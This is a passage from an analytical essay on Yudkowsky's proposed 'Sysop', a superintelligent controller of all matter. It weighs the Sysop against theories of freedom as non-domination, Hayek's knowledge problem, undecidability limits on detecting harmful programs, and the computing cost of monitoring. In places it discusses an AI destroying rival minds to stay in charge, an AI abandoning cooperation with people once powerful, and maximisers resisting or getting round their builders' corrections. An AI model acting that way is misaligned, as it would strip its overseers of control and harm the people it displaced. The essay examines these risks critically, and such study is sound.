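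Yudkowsky quoted all three questions at the end of his reply but answered none of them directly. He thought it totally implausible that a catastrophe would break the whole scheme, but said that if one did, the Sysop would conclude that its role no longer served Friendliness and give it up. Fehlinger could then leave in his "Eganic lifeboat, Sysop-free". Torture and child abuse might return to the universe, but the alternative would have been extinction. This exit would open only once the Sysop itself agreed that the scheme had failed, so it would not help someone who recognized the failure first.

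In December 2001 Yudkowsky told Bradbury that going it alone was possible under a Sysop, though he didn't recommend it. He meant that people could rewire their own neurons without a superintelligence's help. Being able to refuse help is a real freedom, but someone who refuses it still lives under the Sysop.

### Letting people go

A separate universe that nobody can return from would remove one of Yudkowsky's two dangers, because the person inside it could not attack anyone outside. The other danger, hidden victims, would remain. A man who left alone could fill his universe with prisoners. If he left with a friend, the stronger could enslave the other, and nobody outside would know. If all the citizens left together, they would recreate the world of independent powers that the Sysop was supposed to prevent. Even if they all agreed to the risk when they left, the minds they created afterwards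 would never have chosen it.

A generous policy on leaving is hard to defend on Yudkowsky's assumptions. If the odds are the same as for private computers, each departure leads to an average of a million victims. Screening that caught 99.9% of the tormentors would reduce this to a thousand, which is still a lot of victims to accept for one person's independence.

But the same calculation would justify confining everyone for what one person in a million might do. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* discusses a similar problem on a smaller scale, where others expect some people to be very dangerous but those people have not yet committed a crime. If society restrains them, it owes them compensation, and Nozick suggests a pleasant area with resort hotels, fenced and guarded. A Solar System of near-limitless wealth that nobody may leave is much like that resort. But the people Nozick describes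 are confined because of predictions about them in particular, while Corwin would be confined because of what anybody could do with computronium.

Partial exits are possible. Emigrants might leave with tools too crude to run a mind, though their descendants could build better ones. They might ask the Sysop to remove any desire they could have to torment others. Yudkowsky insisted that "Consent - volition - is everything", so he could hardly object to a change they had requested, but the emigrants could not consent for their children. Or their ship might carry a guard that did nothing except prevent them from creating captives. Worley would probably still call that a cage, but it would be much larger, and the Sysop's worst case does not justify a smaller one.

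People who stayed behind might also have reason to want others to leave. Anders Sandberg pointed out that a Sysop could run into some threat while looking for threats. He feared that everyone would then die, because people had lacked the dispersal and freedom that might have saved some of them. Independent colonies would insure against the Sysop's failure only if they could survive without it and were beyond its control, but then it could not rescue anyone the colonists mistreated.

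## Freedom under a ruler that rarely interferes

Most people under a Sysop might never want to leave or see an API error. Yudkowsky thought they would have lost nothing: "No decrement of freedom is involved." His Standing Challenge asked critics to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that a Sysop would prevent. He excluded any "intangible quality", such as "having nanobots fully under my control", and wanted to know what critics would do with the nanobots.

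He didn't explain the exclusion, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose one woman fully controls her nanobots and another controls hers through the API. If the Sysop approves every harmless request, both can build the same houses and write the same music. Full control also lets the first woman burn down her neighbour's house, but nobody thinks she should be able to do that, so it gives her nothing extra that she ought to have.

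The word "should" makes the challenge very hard to meet. If the Sysop always decides correctly, it forbids only what people shouldn't do, so no answer can succeed. If it sometimes decides wrongly, good answers exist, but nobody can be sure of them in advance. Emlyn's complaint that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid therefore had some force. Yudkowsky answered that the issue was how far people expected it to decide correctly. His claim is then only that nobody loses any freedom if the Sysop decides correctly. Fehlinger began his own answer with "I can think of a reason to be nervous, at least." Nervousness doesn't stop anyone from doing anything, so it couldn't count under Yudkowsky's terms.

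Yudkowsky treated freedom as the absence of interference. On this view, people lose freedom only to the extent that others stop them from doing things.

### The slave of a kindly master

The usual counterexample to the view that freedom is the absence of interference is a slave with a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of slaves whose master may legally treat them more or less as he pleases, and could whip them for no reason, but mostly leaves them alone. On this view, the slaves have a good deal of freedom, which many people find very hard to accept.

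The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes that freedom is non-domination, or not being subject to another's unchecked power, even when that power is not used. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces the idea to Roman thought, in which the law protected a free person's standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted, while a slave had no such protection, however much the master allowed. Pettit and others who hold this view call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic.

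*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The Sysop clearly has the capacity to interfere, since it controls all matter and nearly every choice requires some matter. Whether it dominates its citizens therefore depends on whether its power is arbitrary.

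Pettit has explained "arbitrary" in more than one way. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests and ideas of the people affected. By 2012 he was writing about "uncontrolled" interference, meaning interference that the person affected has no control over. A perfectly Friendly Sysop might pass the first test, because its own aims would make it track what people want. It would fail the second unless people could control it, however well it treated them. Even in 1997 Pettit thought that people needed some effective way to contest decisions.

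### Fixed motives, rules and appeals

Suppose the Sysop could never want to hurt anyone. Luck argues that a mind can be incapable of some desires and still be an agent, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun. But the Sysop's conduct could change even if its motives didn't, because each decision would depend on its picture of the world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was true even of the choice to become a Sysop. A citizen could find that something she did yesterday now returns an error, because the Sysop has learned that it hurts somebody. The new decision might be right, but she would have had no part in it.

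Rules would help to some extent. Republicans don't think a court dominates people by enforcing a law if citizens control that law. And if simple rules ran without any mind to interpret them, there might be no one to dominate people. But the Sysop would interpret its own rules and could revise them. Always following them would make it more predictable, but people would still depend on what it decreed, as subjects do under a king who obeys his own decrees.

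Citizens could also appeal to the Sysop's reason, as Brian Atkins suggested. A slave can try to persuade his master too, but he has no recourse if the master is unconvinced.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that no design could easily give people that leverage over a superintelligence, even one with a limited mandate, which is more modest than a Sysop. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change their mandates, and occasionally do. When a human institution does dominate people, reformers can replace its officials or restructure its oversight, but neither remedy would remove domination that comes from the gap in ability between people and the AI. A formal right to overrule the AI is little use to people who can't exercise it, and they might not even recognise when its interference was arbitrary.

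Rost anticipates the complaint that his tests come from democratic and republican theory, so a superintelligence was bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. For example, central banks largely meet the demand for accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the test of legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass the test of non-domination. If the gap in ability between a superintelligence and humans is enough for domination, none could. Rost thinks the problem calls for new political theory.

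His argument does not fully fit the Sysop, because he assumes that the gap is permanent, while Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to help people become superintelligent themselves. Citizens who did so might follow its reasoning and know when it had wronged them, but they could do nothing about it, because the Sysop would still control all the matter they could use. People who chose to remain biological would be unable to follow its reasoning or know when it had wronged them.

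### Does unused power matter?

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), deny that we need Pettit's concept to explain what is wrong with slavery. They measure freedom by the probability that other people will leave you able to carry out various combinations of actions. Combinations matter because a slave may be able to visit his sister, or to tell his master what he thinks of him, but he isn't free to do both if speaking his mind would lead his master to prevent the visit. On this measure, power doesn't reduce freedom if its holder will certainly never use it and nobody has to change their behavior because of it.

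If a woman has a plan with a hundred steps, and a moody master has an independent 1% chance of blocking each step, her chance of completing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Her chance is 99% if she instead lives under a Sysop that has a 1% chance of being malevolent from the start and otherwise never interferes with her. The Sysop would also stop everyone else from interfering. Yudkowsky wrote that the only difference between living under it and living out of its reach is that "nobody else can interfere with you either". If criminals and rivals would otherwise have had a 5% chance of wrecking her plan, the Sysop raises her chance from 95% to 99% and so makes her freer. By Carter and Kramer's measure, Yudkowsky could have claimed that the Sysop increases freedom, rather than only denying that it reduces it.

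Pettit replies that a slave could then free himself by flattery. If he charms his master, interference becomes less likely, so he becomes freer, although his master has as much power as before. Carter and Kramer can answer that the slave has lost every combination of actions that includes refusing to flatter. This is a good answer, and it is easier to give in the Sysop's case, because a mind without vanity would not respond to flattery and nobody would need to try it. People might still avoid harmless things that they feared the Sysop would forbid, which would be a loss of freedom on either view.

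### From the master to the law of physics

The kind master is a poor test of the two theories because his rule is objectionable under both. If each year he has a 1% chance of dying and leaving his slaves to a cruel heir, the chance that this happens within forty years is about one in three. The slaves therefore have good reason to worry about interference, even if none has happened yet. The example may be persuasive partly because we know that human kindness is unreliable.

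Nobody disputes that a law of physics can limit what people do without putting them under someone's power. Gravity, for example, stops people from jumping over houses.

The two sides disagree about a mind that reliably acts like a law of physics. It leaves people the same options as the law would, with the same probabilities, so Carter and Kramer should see no difference in freedom, as Yudkowsky did. A republican can object that you would be building your house by the mind's permission, which you don't need under a law of physics. But if the mind could not refuse under any circumstances, it is hard to see what the permission amounts to, and a republican who still finds domination here has to explain why the mind is any more of a master than a thermostat is.

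The Sysop, however, would have to judge whether someone had really consented, whether a program contained a person, and whether its earlier judgements still held. People would depend on those judgements even if all of them were correct. Simple rules would leave less to its judgement but protect people less well, so better protection seems to require some domination.

Republicans could still decide that the Sysop's protection was worth living under its power. They object to private masters as much as to tyrants, and the Sysop would free everyone from violent husbands, slave-owners and anyone else who could threaten them. Pettit himself wondered in 1997, in a passage Luck quotes, whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of state he recommended. Since he holds that domination comes in degrees, a republican can compare domination by many weaker masters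 with domination by one extremely powerful one. The comparison is difficult because a good Sysop would have more power than any tyrant in history but use almost none of it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that republicans give to non-domination, and Pettit addresses his challenge in a 2026 paper. Kolodny thinks people's objection is often to being another person's inferior. On that account, it matters whether the Sysop is a person. Yudkowsky always insisted that it would be nothing like a tribal chief. If he was right, citizens might depend on it completely without ranking below anyone.

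### Domination for the right reasons

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. He points out that God, if he exists, has even more power over us and would be even harder to overthrow. Anyone who rejects a friendly superintelligence because it would dominate us should therefore hope that there is no God. People who want God to exist must give up some part of the argument, and Luck suggests giving up the premise that we should want to be completely free.

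Luck compares two futures in which humanity has become decadent and fearful and decides to strike first against every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates us. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving a suitable AI able to intervene for the right reasons.

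The example shows that avoiding domination isn't all that matters. But Luck describes the AI's reasons as right from the outset, just as Yudkowsky's challenge allowed for a Sysop that decided correctly. People choosing whether to build one would not have that guarantee. The comparison with God also leaves out the builders, who would subject all their neighbours to a Sysop by launching it, whereas hoping that a benevolent God exists imposes nothing on anyone else. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

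A ruler can also get its way without blocking anything. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of liberty to advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence what people think and do without their noticing, while people have little power over the algorithms. A Sysop that helped people with almost everything would have far more opportunity to shape what they wanted. If it led someone to stop wanting something, he would never ask for it and so never see an error message. The Standing Challenge would not catch this, because he could not name what he had lost.

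### Would protection weaken people?

A Sysop could also change people without trying to influence them. In September 2000, Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky that a "Protector" might remove much of people's motivation to improve themselves, because improving "would simply matter a lot less". It might keep people from killing one another, but she didn't see how it would make them wiser or saner. She thought it more likely that people would enhance themselves and learn to live together, and that this would get humanity through its crises.

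Fear of disaster is only one reason for self-improvement. People also learn languages and practise the violin, and a Sysop would not stop them. Her point is stronger for moral and political skills. If no quarrel can lead to violence, people have less reason to learn how to settle quarrels. This would be a serious problem only if the Sysop failed.

Yudkowsky took up a related worry in two essays around the start of 2009. In *Free to Optimize*, he mentions children who never become strong after their parents leave them a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, though he notes that not every child responds this way. He warns that help can be strong enough to cut the link between people's choices and what happens to them and, separately, that people may stop trying if they believe help is reliable enough.

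He illustrates the first with an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. You seem to have done 99.975% of the work. But if you had done nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Compare this with an AI that gives you a million whatever you do:

| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless |
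|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives you far more money but takes less control of your life, because every dollar you earn still makes a difference. One of the essay's two imaginary speakers worries that the value of help then depends on the exact algorithm the AI used to decide on it. A reader replied that it was clearer to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. That seems right, and a simple way to test a Sysop is to ask whether you would have ended up with less if you had tried less.

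Yudkowsky tentatively proposed a world that runs on better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. He noted that nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because people know how gravity works and that it makes no exceptions. In 2001 he had compared the Sysop to physical law because its motives would be solid and impartial, but now he also wanted people to be able to understand the rules. Another reader doubted this was possible, because the improvements people want concern complicated things and might need an intelligence to apply them.

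### Who gets to be the main character

In the other essay, *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful society run by superintelligent Minds. Its human citizens live for about four hundred years, ask a Mind for whatever they want, and don't seem to get any smarter. They have everything except a sense of being useful, and the Minds don't need them. Yudkowsky argues that the Minds would take over the role of main character even if they never manipulated or interfered with people. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes.

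He recommends keeping superintelligences off the "playing field" where ordinary people live, or giving those people different emotions so that they don't mind being outclassed. He prefers to let existing people grow into Minds gradually, at whatever pace makes for a good life. He also wants the first superintelligence to lack subjective experience, if possible, because creating a new kind of sentient mind can't be undone and he does not want to decide on his own authority that humanity should give up its place to one.

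Yudkowsky keeps much of the earlier scheme in these essays. He still expects a superintelligence to reshape the conditions of life, wants people to become superintelligent, and refuses to let programmers settle the moral questions in advance. But he takes people's feelings about being ruled more seriously. In December 2001 he dismissed the fear of minds as a human "phobia", whereas in 2009 he treated the wish to steer one's own life as a value that a Friendly AI must respect. He also came to prefer stable rules to a helper that grants requests.

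A ruler without feelings would be less of a rival for the leading role, but Pettit's objection would largely remain, because the ruler would still decide what people could do with their matter.

The later proposal may supply an answer to the Standing Challenge. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out that, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once and could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous. To keep the others as main characters, the superintelligence would have to slow that person down. The reader called it an odd moral stance to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for it. Becoming as intelligent as you like, as fast as you like, is a concrete goal that violates nobody's rights.

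## Whether one controller could know enough

A Sysop could leave people free only if it could tell harmless requests from harmful ones. In August 2001 Anders Sandberg argued that it could never know enough to do this. He saw the scenario as the old scheme of an enlightened despot "put in a fresh sf setting". He wrote that such despots cannot exist because they need accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can get. An AI ruler would have to handle about as much information as the whole society processes, and its own activity would add to what it had to analyse. He also thought that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing could establish whether they are dangerous, so the controller would have to restrict growth or let those threats through.

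Brian Atkins replied the same day. He thought the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex single mind in its territory. It would have to study each new thing only once, because it would then have the "recipe". It could also place copies of itself wherever people went. He expected the overhead to be fairly steady, like that of electricity or government.

### Knowing what people want

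Economists had been arguing about despots of this kind for eighty years. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If nobody owned factories and machines privately, nobody would trade them, so there would be no prices for comparing ways to use them. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself and change them whenever it saw a shortage or a surplus.

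Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. He granted that finding the best use of resources would be purely a problem of logic for a mind with all the relevant facts, but he denied that any single mind could have them. A shipper may know that a steamer is about to sail half empty, or a manager that a machine is standing idle. Facts like these change daily and disappear from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why.

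This is a strong argument against a controller that runs the economy, but Yudkowsky's Sysop would not run it. Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, asked how many operations the Sysop would need to examine every path society might take and pick the best. Yudkowsky replied that he did not propose telling it to create the best of all possible worlds, only to be friendly while preserving individual rights. Under such a Sysop, the owner of some tin would decide whether to sell it, and prices would form as they do now. The Sysop would need to know only whether the seller owned the tin and had agreed to the sale.

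Her agreement is also a fact about her preferences, but she can report it with a yes or no. A planner would have to weigh her wish for the tin against everyone else's.

Vetoes do not avoid Hayek's problem completely, because some harms are a matter of degree. Every computer gives off heat, which makes the neighbours' computers harder to cool. Banning all heat would stop computing altogether, but setting no limit would let one owner overheat another's computers. To find the best limit in between, the Sysop would have to compare the value of each owner's computing. It could instead set a rough limit and let the owners trade allowances. They would then do most of the comparing themselves, though whoever the first limit favoured would start out richer.

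### Planning with better machines

Computers have raised hopes for central planning before. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and the CIA set up a special taskforce in response. AI has revived the question of whether a central planner could succeed, and therefore whether Sandberg's first argument holds against a controller that does more than veto.

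*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens both obstacles Hayek described. AI can turn know-how that people could not articulate into data that a head office can copy, and it can process far more data than any manager. Even in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

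Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, but the headquarters can handle the affairs of only K of them. Joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's investment by λ, and a manager working alone can get a fraction α of the undirected return. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is more efficient whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.2. If the headquarters can handle ten of them, joint direction must multiply returns by about 12 to meet this condition. If AI lets it handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Centralisation may be worthwhile even at lower factors, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

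The model compares arrangements by the total surplus they produce. That measure suits a chain of cafés better than a population whose members disagree about what is worth producing. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, Goldfarb has "quibbles" with extending the model to command economies. He adds that headquarters has much unwritten know-how of its own, and that AI could equally give this to a café owner and let her leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves point out that AIs may create new contingencies as fast as other AIs learn to foresee them, which is close to what Sandberg feared.

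*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies with 150 sectors. The planner's average loss was 0.10 and the better market's was 0.27, where lower is better. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design helped the planner. The planner used the table of which industries supply which, while the market firms did not, and in a typical run about 41% of sectors had no firm at all. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, which anyone deciding whether to accept a Sysop cannot assume.

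Computing power is probably no longer the main difficulty. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper on automated planning, treats that question as settled but accepts that a planner would still not know what to compute. The AI company Thinking Machines also argues, in a passage that DBx (2026) quotes with approval, that more intelligence does not solve the problem because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts that AI could make planning work in theory, but expects even benign centralisation to do economic and political harm.

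These arguments concern planners with ordinary limits. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026), which restates Mises's argument as a mathematical decision problem, expressly excludes a planner that is a deity. A Sysop present in all matter would be closer to a deity than to a Soviet ministry, because it could observe local conditions directly instead of relying on statistics.

A more radical version of Hayek's argument is still a problem for the Sysop. *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate*, published in The Daily Economy, argues that bargaining creates economic knowledge, so there is nothing to collect before people bargain. The Sysop might get around this by simulating the bargainers, but the simulation, like Corwin's experiment, might contain citizens. Letting people trade may be the easiest way to find out what they would agree to.

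### Threats that no test can settle

Atkins asked Sandberg for an example of an undecidable threat. Atkins thought the Sysop could simulate anything it encountered to see what that thing would do, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop.

Even a short program can be hard to verify as harmless. Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tests these numbers in order and fires a laser at the neighbour's house if it finds an exception. If the Sysop simulates the program for a billion years and nothing happens, the next number might still set off the laser. A superintelligence might prove the conjecture and so show that this program is harmless, but it could not do the same for every harmless program of this kind.

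Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended the result with what is now called Rice's theorem, proving that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Behaviour here means what the program outputs for each input.

The Sysop cannot have a perfect test for whether a program ever fires the laser. If it had one, we could take any program, disconnect its outputs, and add an instruction at the end to fire. The new program would fire exactly when the original one stopped, so the laser test would also determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no such test exists.

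Hidden victims may leave no trace in a program's output, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, but a similar argument does. Someone could write a program that runs a harmless search through numbers and starts torturing a simulated person if the search ever succeeds.

Turing's result assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, posted to the SL4 list, Powell (2009) pointed out that a machine with finite memory must eventually stop, run out of memory or return to an earlier state and loop forever. A long enough simulation would therefore settle every case, but this is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Powell suggested checking small parts separately. A function that takes five bytes of input has only about a trillion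 possible inputs, and a machine could try them all. But checking the parts isn't enough, because every torture program consists of instructions that are harmless by themselves.

Yudkowsky had little patience with such arguments. When Leitl raised the limits of prediction in 2000, Yudkowsky answered that people manage to cross the street without getting hit by cars. That is a fair reply about traffic and the weather, but it is weaker against an opponent, who could choose the Goldbach laser because the Sysop could not predict it.

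### Refusing, or waiting to see

Undecidability would rule out such a controller only if it had to classify every program correctly. It could instead run only programs that had been proved harmless. Linux does something similar with small programs that users load into its kernel. A verifier must first establish that a program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, and it sometimes rejects harmless programs.

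If a program is ever going to fire the laser, a long enough simulation will show it firing. The programs that stay undecided forever are therefore all harmless, but the Sysop could never know that a particular program was one of them, so it would go on refusing them.

A mathematician who only wanted to study Goldbach's conjecture could leave out the laser. An upload who wanted to rewrite her own mind would find the rule much harder to satisfy, because she would have to prove that none of her future selves would ever hurt anyone. Nobody could prove that even about an ordinary person. A Sysop that insisted on proof would have to stop people from growing, which is the first half of Sandberg's dilemma.

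The Sysop could make proofs easier by restricting people to a simple programming language. A subscriber to the Cryptography mailing list who signed as Jon wrote that people tend to extend secure systems of this kind to do things the systems don't support, and are likely to make them insecure. Nobody could extend the language without the Sysop's approval, but people would have just as much reason to want to.

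The other possibility is to let programs run and block only harmful effects. The Sysop could stop the laser if the Goldbach program tried to fire it, so it would not have to predict whether that would ever happen. The upload could rewrite her mind as she liked, and the Sysop would step in only if she attacked somebody. This avoids the problem of undecidability for every harm that has to pass through matter the Sysop controls, provided the Sysop recognises the harm in time.

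It does not work as well for victims inside a computer. A victim would suffer until the Sysop noticed her. At the millionfold speed that Price expected of uploads, a one-second delay would last more than eleven days for her. The Sysop would have to accept some brief suffering or forbid some harmless programs.

### The cost of watching

Leitl also asked, "how much resources will it leave us?" In a simple model where each unit of computing by citizens requires c units of checking, the controller uses c/(1 + c) of all computing.

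Sandberg thought that the controller would also have to analyse itself. If checking one unit of computing takes c units, the controller's share of all computing rises from c/(1 + c) to c when it must also check its own.

| Units of checking per unit of computing (c) | Controller's share | Share if it must also check itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
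| 1 | 50% | impossible |
| 2.3 | 70% | impossible |
| 9 | 90% | impossible |

At c = 1 in the last column, the controller would need all the computing there is. Sandberg's picture of a society that spends most of its resources monitoring itself is therefore correct only if checking takes a lot of computing.

With Atkins's own method, c would be about 1, because simulating an unfamiliar program generally takes at least as much computing as running it. His stored recipes would lower c. If 2% of all computing were new and the Sysop could look up the rest with a hundredth of the computing needed to run it, c would be about 0.03 and the controller's share about 3%.

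But a recipe covers only what the Sysop has already seen a program do. Some programs run other programs, so what they do depends almost entirely on the file they receive. Similarly, a person who behaved well yesterday may act differently in new circumstances today. In a society made up mostly of minds, very little of the computing may be familiar enough to look up.

Checking can take far less computation than simulating when the question is exact. Suppose an owner claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with a million rows and a million columns. The ordinary method takes 10¹⁸ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer by applying the two tables and their claimed product to a random column of zeros and ones. This takes about 3 × 10¹² multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Twenty repetitions leave less than one chance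 in a million of missing an error, and still take only about 0.006% as many multiplications as the original calculation. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed that one reliable PC could monitor many supercomputers running unreliable software, if the supercomputers supply their results in a suitable form.

Methods like these show that a machine carried out a particular computation correctly, but not that the computation was harmless. The PC could confirm that a supercomputer had faithfully run the program its owner declared, even if that program tortured somebody. A quick check for suffering would need an exact definition of it. Even then, there might be no short proof that nobody in a program is suffering, because the proof would have to rule out victims everywhere in the program, while a single victim is enough to show that the program is cruel.

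### How big the controller might become

Philip Goetz estimated in a LessWrong comment how much of all computronium the controller, or Sysop, would hold. He assumed that the sizes of intelligent minds follow a power law, with a few very large minds and many small ones. The Sysop would be the largest, with about 20% to 50%. He thought it would probably destroy any AI that reached the second tier in order to stay in charge, and so end up with 70% to 90%.

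In the model, 70% means c is about 2.3 and 90% means c is 9, so the controller would use between about two and nine units of computing for every unit that citizens used. But Goetz did not derive his figures from the computing needed to check anything, and a power law alone does not imply them. If the second-largest mind were half the size of the largest, the third a third of the size, and so on through six billion minds, the largest would have only about 4% of the total. If size instead fell with the square of rank, the largest would have about 61%. His estimate is a conjecture, and the step from 50% to 90% also assumes a Sysop that kills its most successful citizens, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky proposed.

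Goetz objected that a Sysop without feelings would waste the computronium it used, because sentience is one of the basic goods. But whether the computronium would be wasted depends on what the Sysop achieves. Something without feelings can still be worth the material it uses, as a lock is.

Even a very large overhead might be bearable. By Yudkowsky's figures, if the controller took 90% of the sunlight, each of the original six billion people would still have enough to run the equivalent of 600 trillion brains. The loss would mainly affect people who did not yet exist, because a society with a tenth of the computing could run only a tenth as many minds.

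If, as Atkins claimed, the Sysop need only match the most complex single mind, the overhead would be tiny. With six billion citizens holding equal shares, matching one of them would take less than a billionth of their combined computing. Jim Fehlinger had presumed instead that the Sysop must out-think any combination of its clients. If that required as much computing as the combination had, the Sysop would need half the citizens' combined computing to counter a conspiracy of half of them (c = 0.5), and an amount equal to all of it if they all conspired (c = 1). Fehlinger concluded that the Sysop would have to keep enhancing itself for as long as its clients kept growing, perhaps for ever.

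Uploaded minds might be able to merge, and a thousand conspirators who did so would become a single, more complex mind. Atkins's condition would then become Fehlinger's. The Sysop would still have one great advantage, because the conspirators would have to think and communicate on hardware it controlled. It might detect a plot it could not have devised, or cut off the plotters' power. But that advantage would last only while the Sysop understood enough of what they were doing to recognize a plot.

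### Many copies, one set of facts

Atkins's local copies of the controller are the best reply to Hayek, because each copy would be the "man on the spot" who Hayek thought should make the decisions. Leitl asked what the copies would do when they disagreed. Yudkowsky did not expect their motives to conflict, just as he did not expect different parts of the system to arrive at different laws of arithmetic.

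Copies with the same motives can still make conflicting decisions if they know different things. Suppose a dishonest owner has an agent near Neptune, about four light hours from Earth. She sells an asteroid to a buyer on Earth, and at the same moment her agent sells it to somebody else. Each local copy finds a willing seller and buyer and approves the sale, because news of the other sale has not arrived. Two people now own the same asteroid, even though both copies applied the rules correctly.

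The Sysop could prevent this by keeping the title to each asteroid in one place and making every buyer wait for confirmation from there. If the register were on Earth, an upload near Neptune, thinking at the speed Price expected, would experience the wait as more than 900 years.

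## Whether the controller could be trusted and corrected

A controller with all the knowledge it needed could still misuse it. People have long feared that power corrupts whoever holds it. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI should acquire enormous power, but he made this view "strictly contingent" on the claim that power can corrupt only humans.

### Why power corrupts people

His explanation is evolutionary. In his example, four equally able hunter-gatherers all want to be chief. The first admits that he wants the perks, so nobody has a reason to support him. The second promises to serve the tribe about as well as anyone else would, so nobody has a reason to prefer her. The third wants the perks and lies about it, but the tribe is good at spotting liars. The fourth wins because he sincerely but wrongly believes that he would serve the tribe far better than his rivals. Over many generations,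 evolution favours people who seek power, honestly believe they seek it for everyone's good, and then abuse it.

Yudkowsky regarded this tendency as a complex adaptation, which only a long history of selection or a deliberate designer could produce. He wrote that such adaptations would not appear in a program by themselves, and that a Friendly AI would not lust for power because nobody would design it to. On this view, the rule against letting anyone hold too much power applies to humans, who have found no other practical way to keep one another free.

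This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to behave like Nero just because it has Nero's power. But power is useful as well as enjoyable. Yudkowsky himself mentions an AI whose goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. It would have good reason to cooperate with people while they could help or hurt it, but that reason would disappear once it could build the cheesecake without them. The people it pushed aside would probably say that power had corrupted it, although its aims had never changed.

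### Wrong goals and honest mistakes

Corruption means that power changes a ruler's aims for the worse. A controller could also have the wrong aims from the start, or have the right aims but act on a false belief, and the evolutionary argument does not address either danger. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives an example of wrong aims: programmers who train an AI to make people smile may get one that fills the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. A Sysop with the right aims could want to prevent torture but fail to free somebody's simulated prisoners because it wrongly concluded that they were unconscious.

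If engineers fixed an AI's aims so firmly that no amount of power could corrupt them, they would also lock in any errors in those aims. Yudkowsky recalls noticing early on that a self-modifying machine built to maximise one unchanging quantity won't let anyone alter that choice of quantity. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents simple mathematical models in which catastrophe remains possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees about an AI's aims. The models can't show how often such guarantees would fail to prevent catastrophe. The paper also warns that a maximiser might try to get round researchers' corrections.

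In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would treat its own aims as possibly mistaken. He thought programmer error "nearly certain" and wanted a design that could recover from it. The AI would treat what its programmers told it as evidence about a goal that existed outside its code, much as a student treats a textbook as evidence about chemistry. If it later found that they had got something wrong, correcting the error would serve the aim it already had. This works as long as the part of the AI that does the learning is sound; otherwise the AI will use a faulty standard to decide what counts as a correction.

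### What the builders could check

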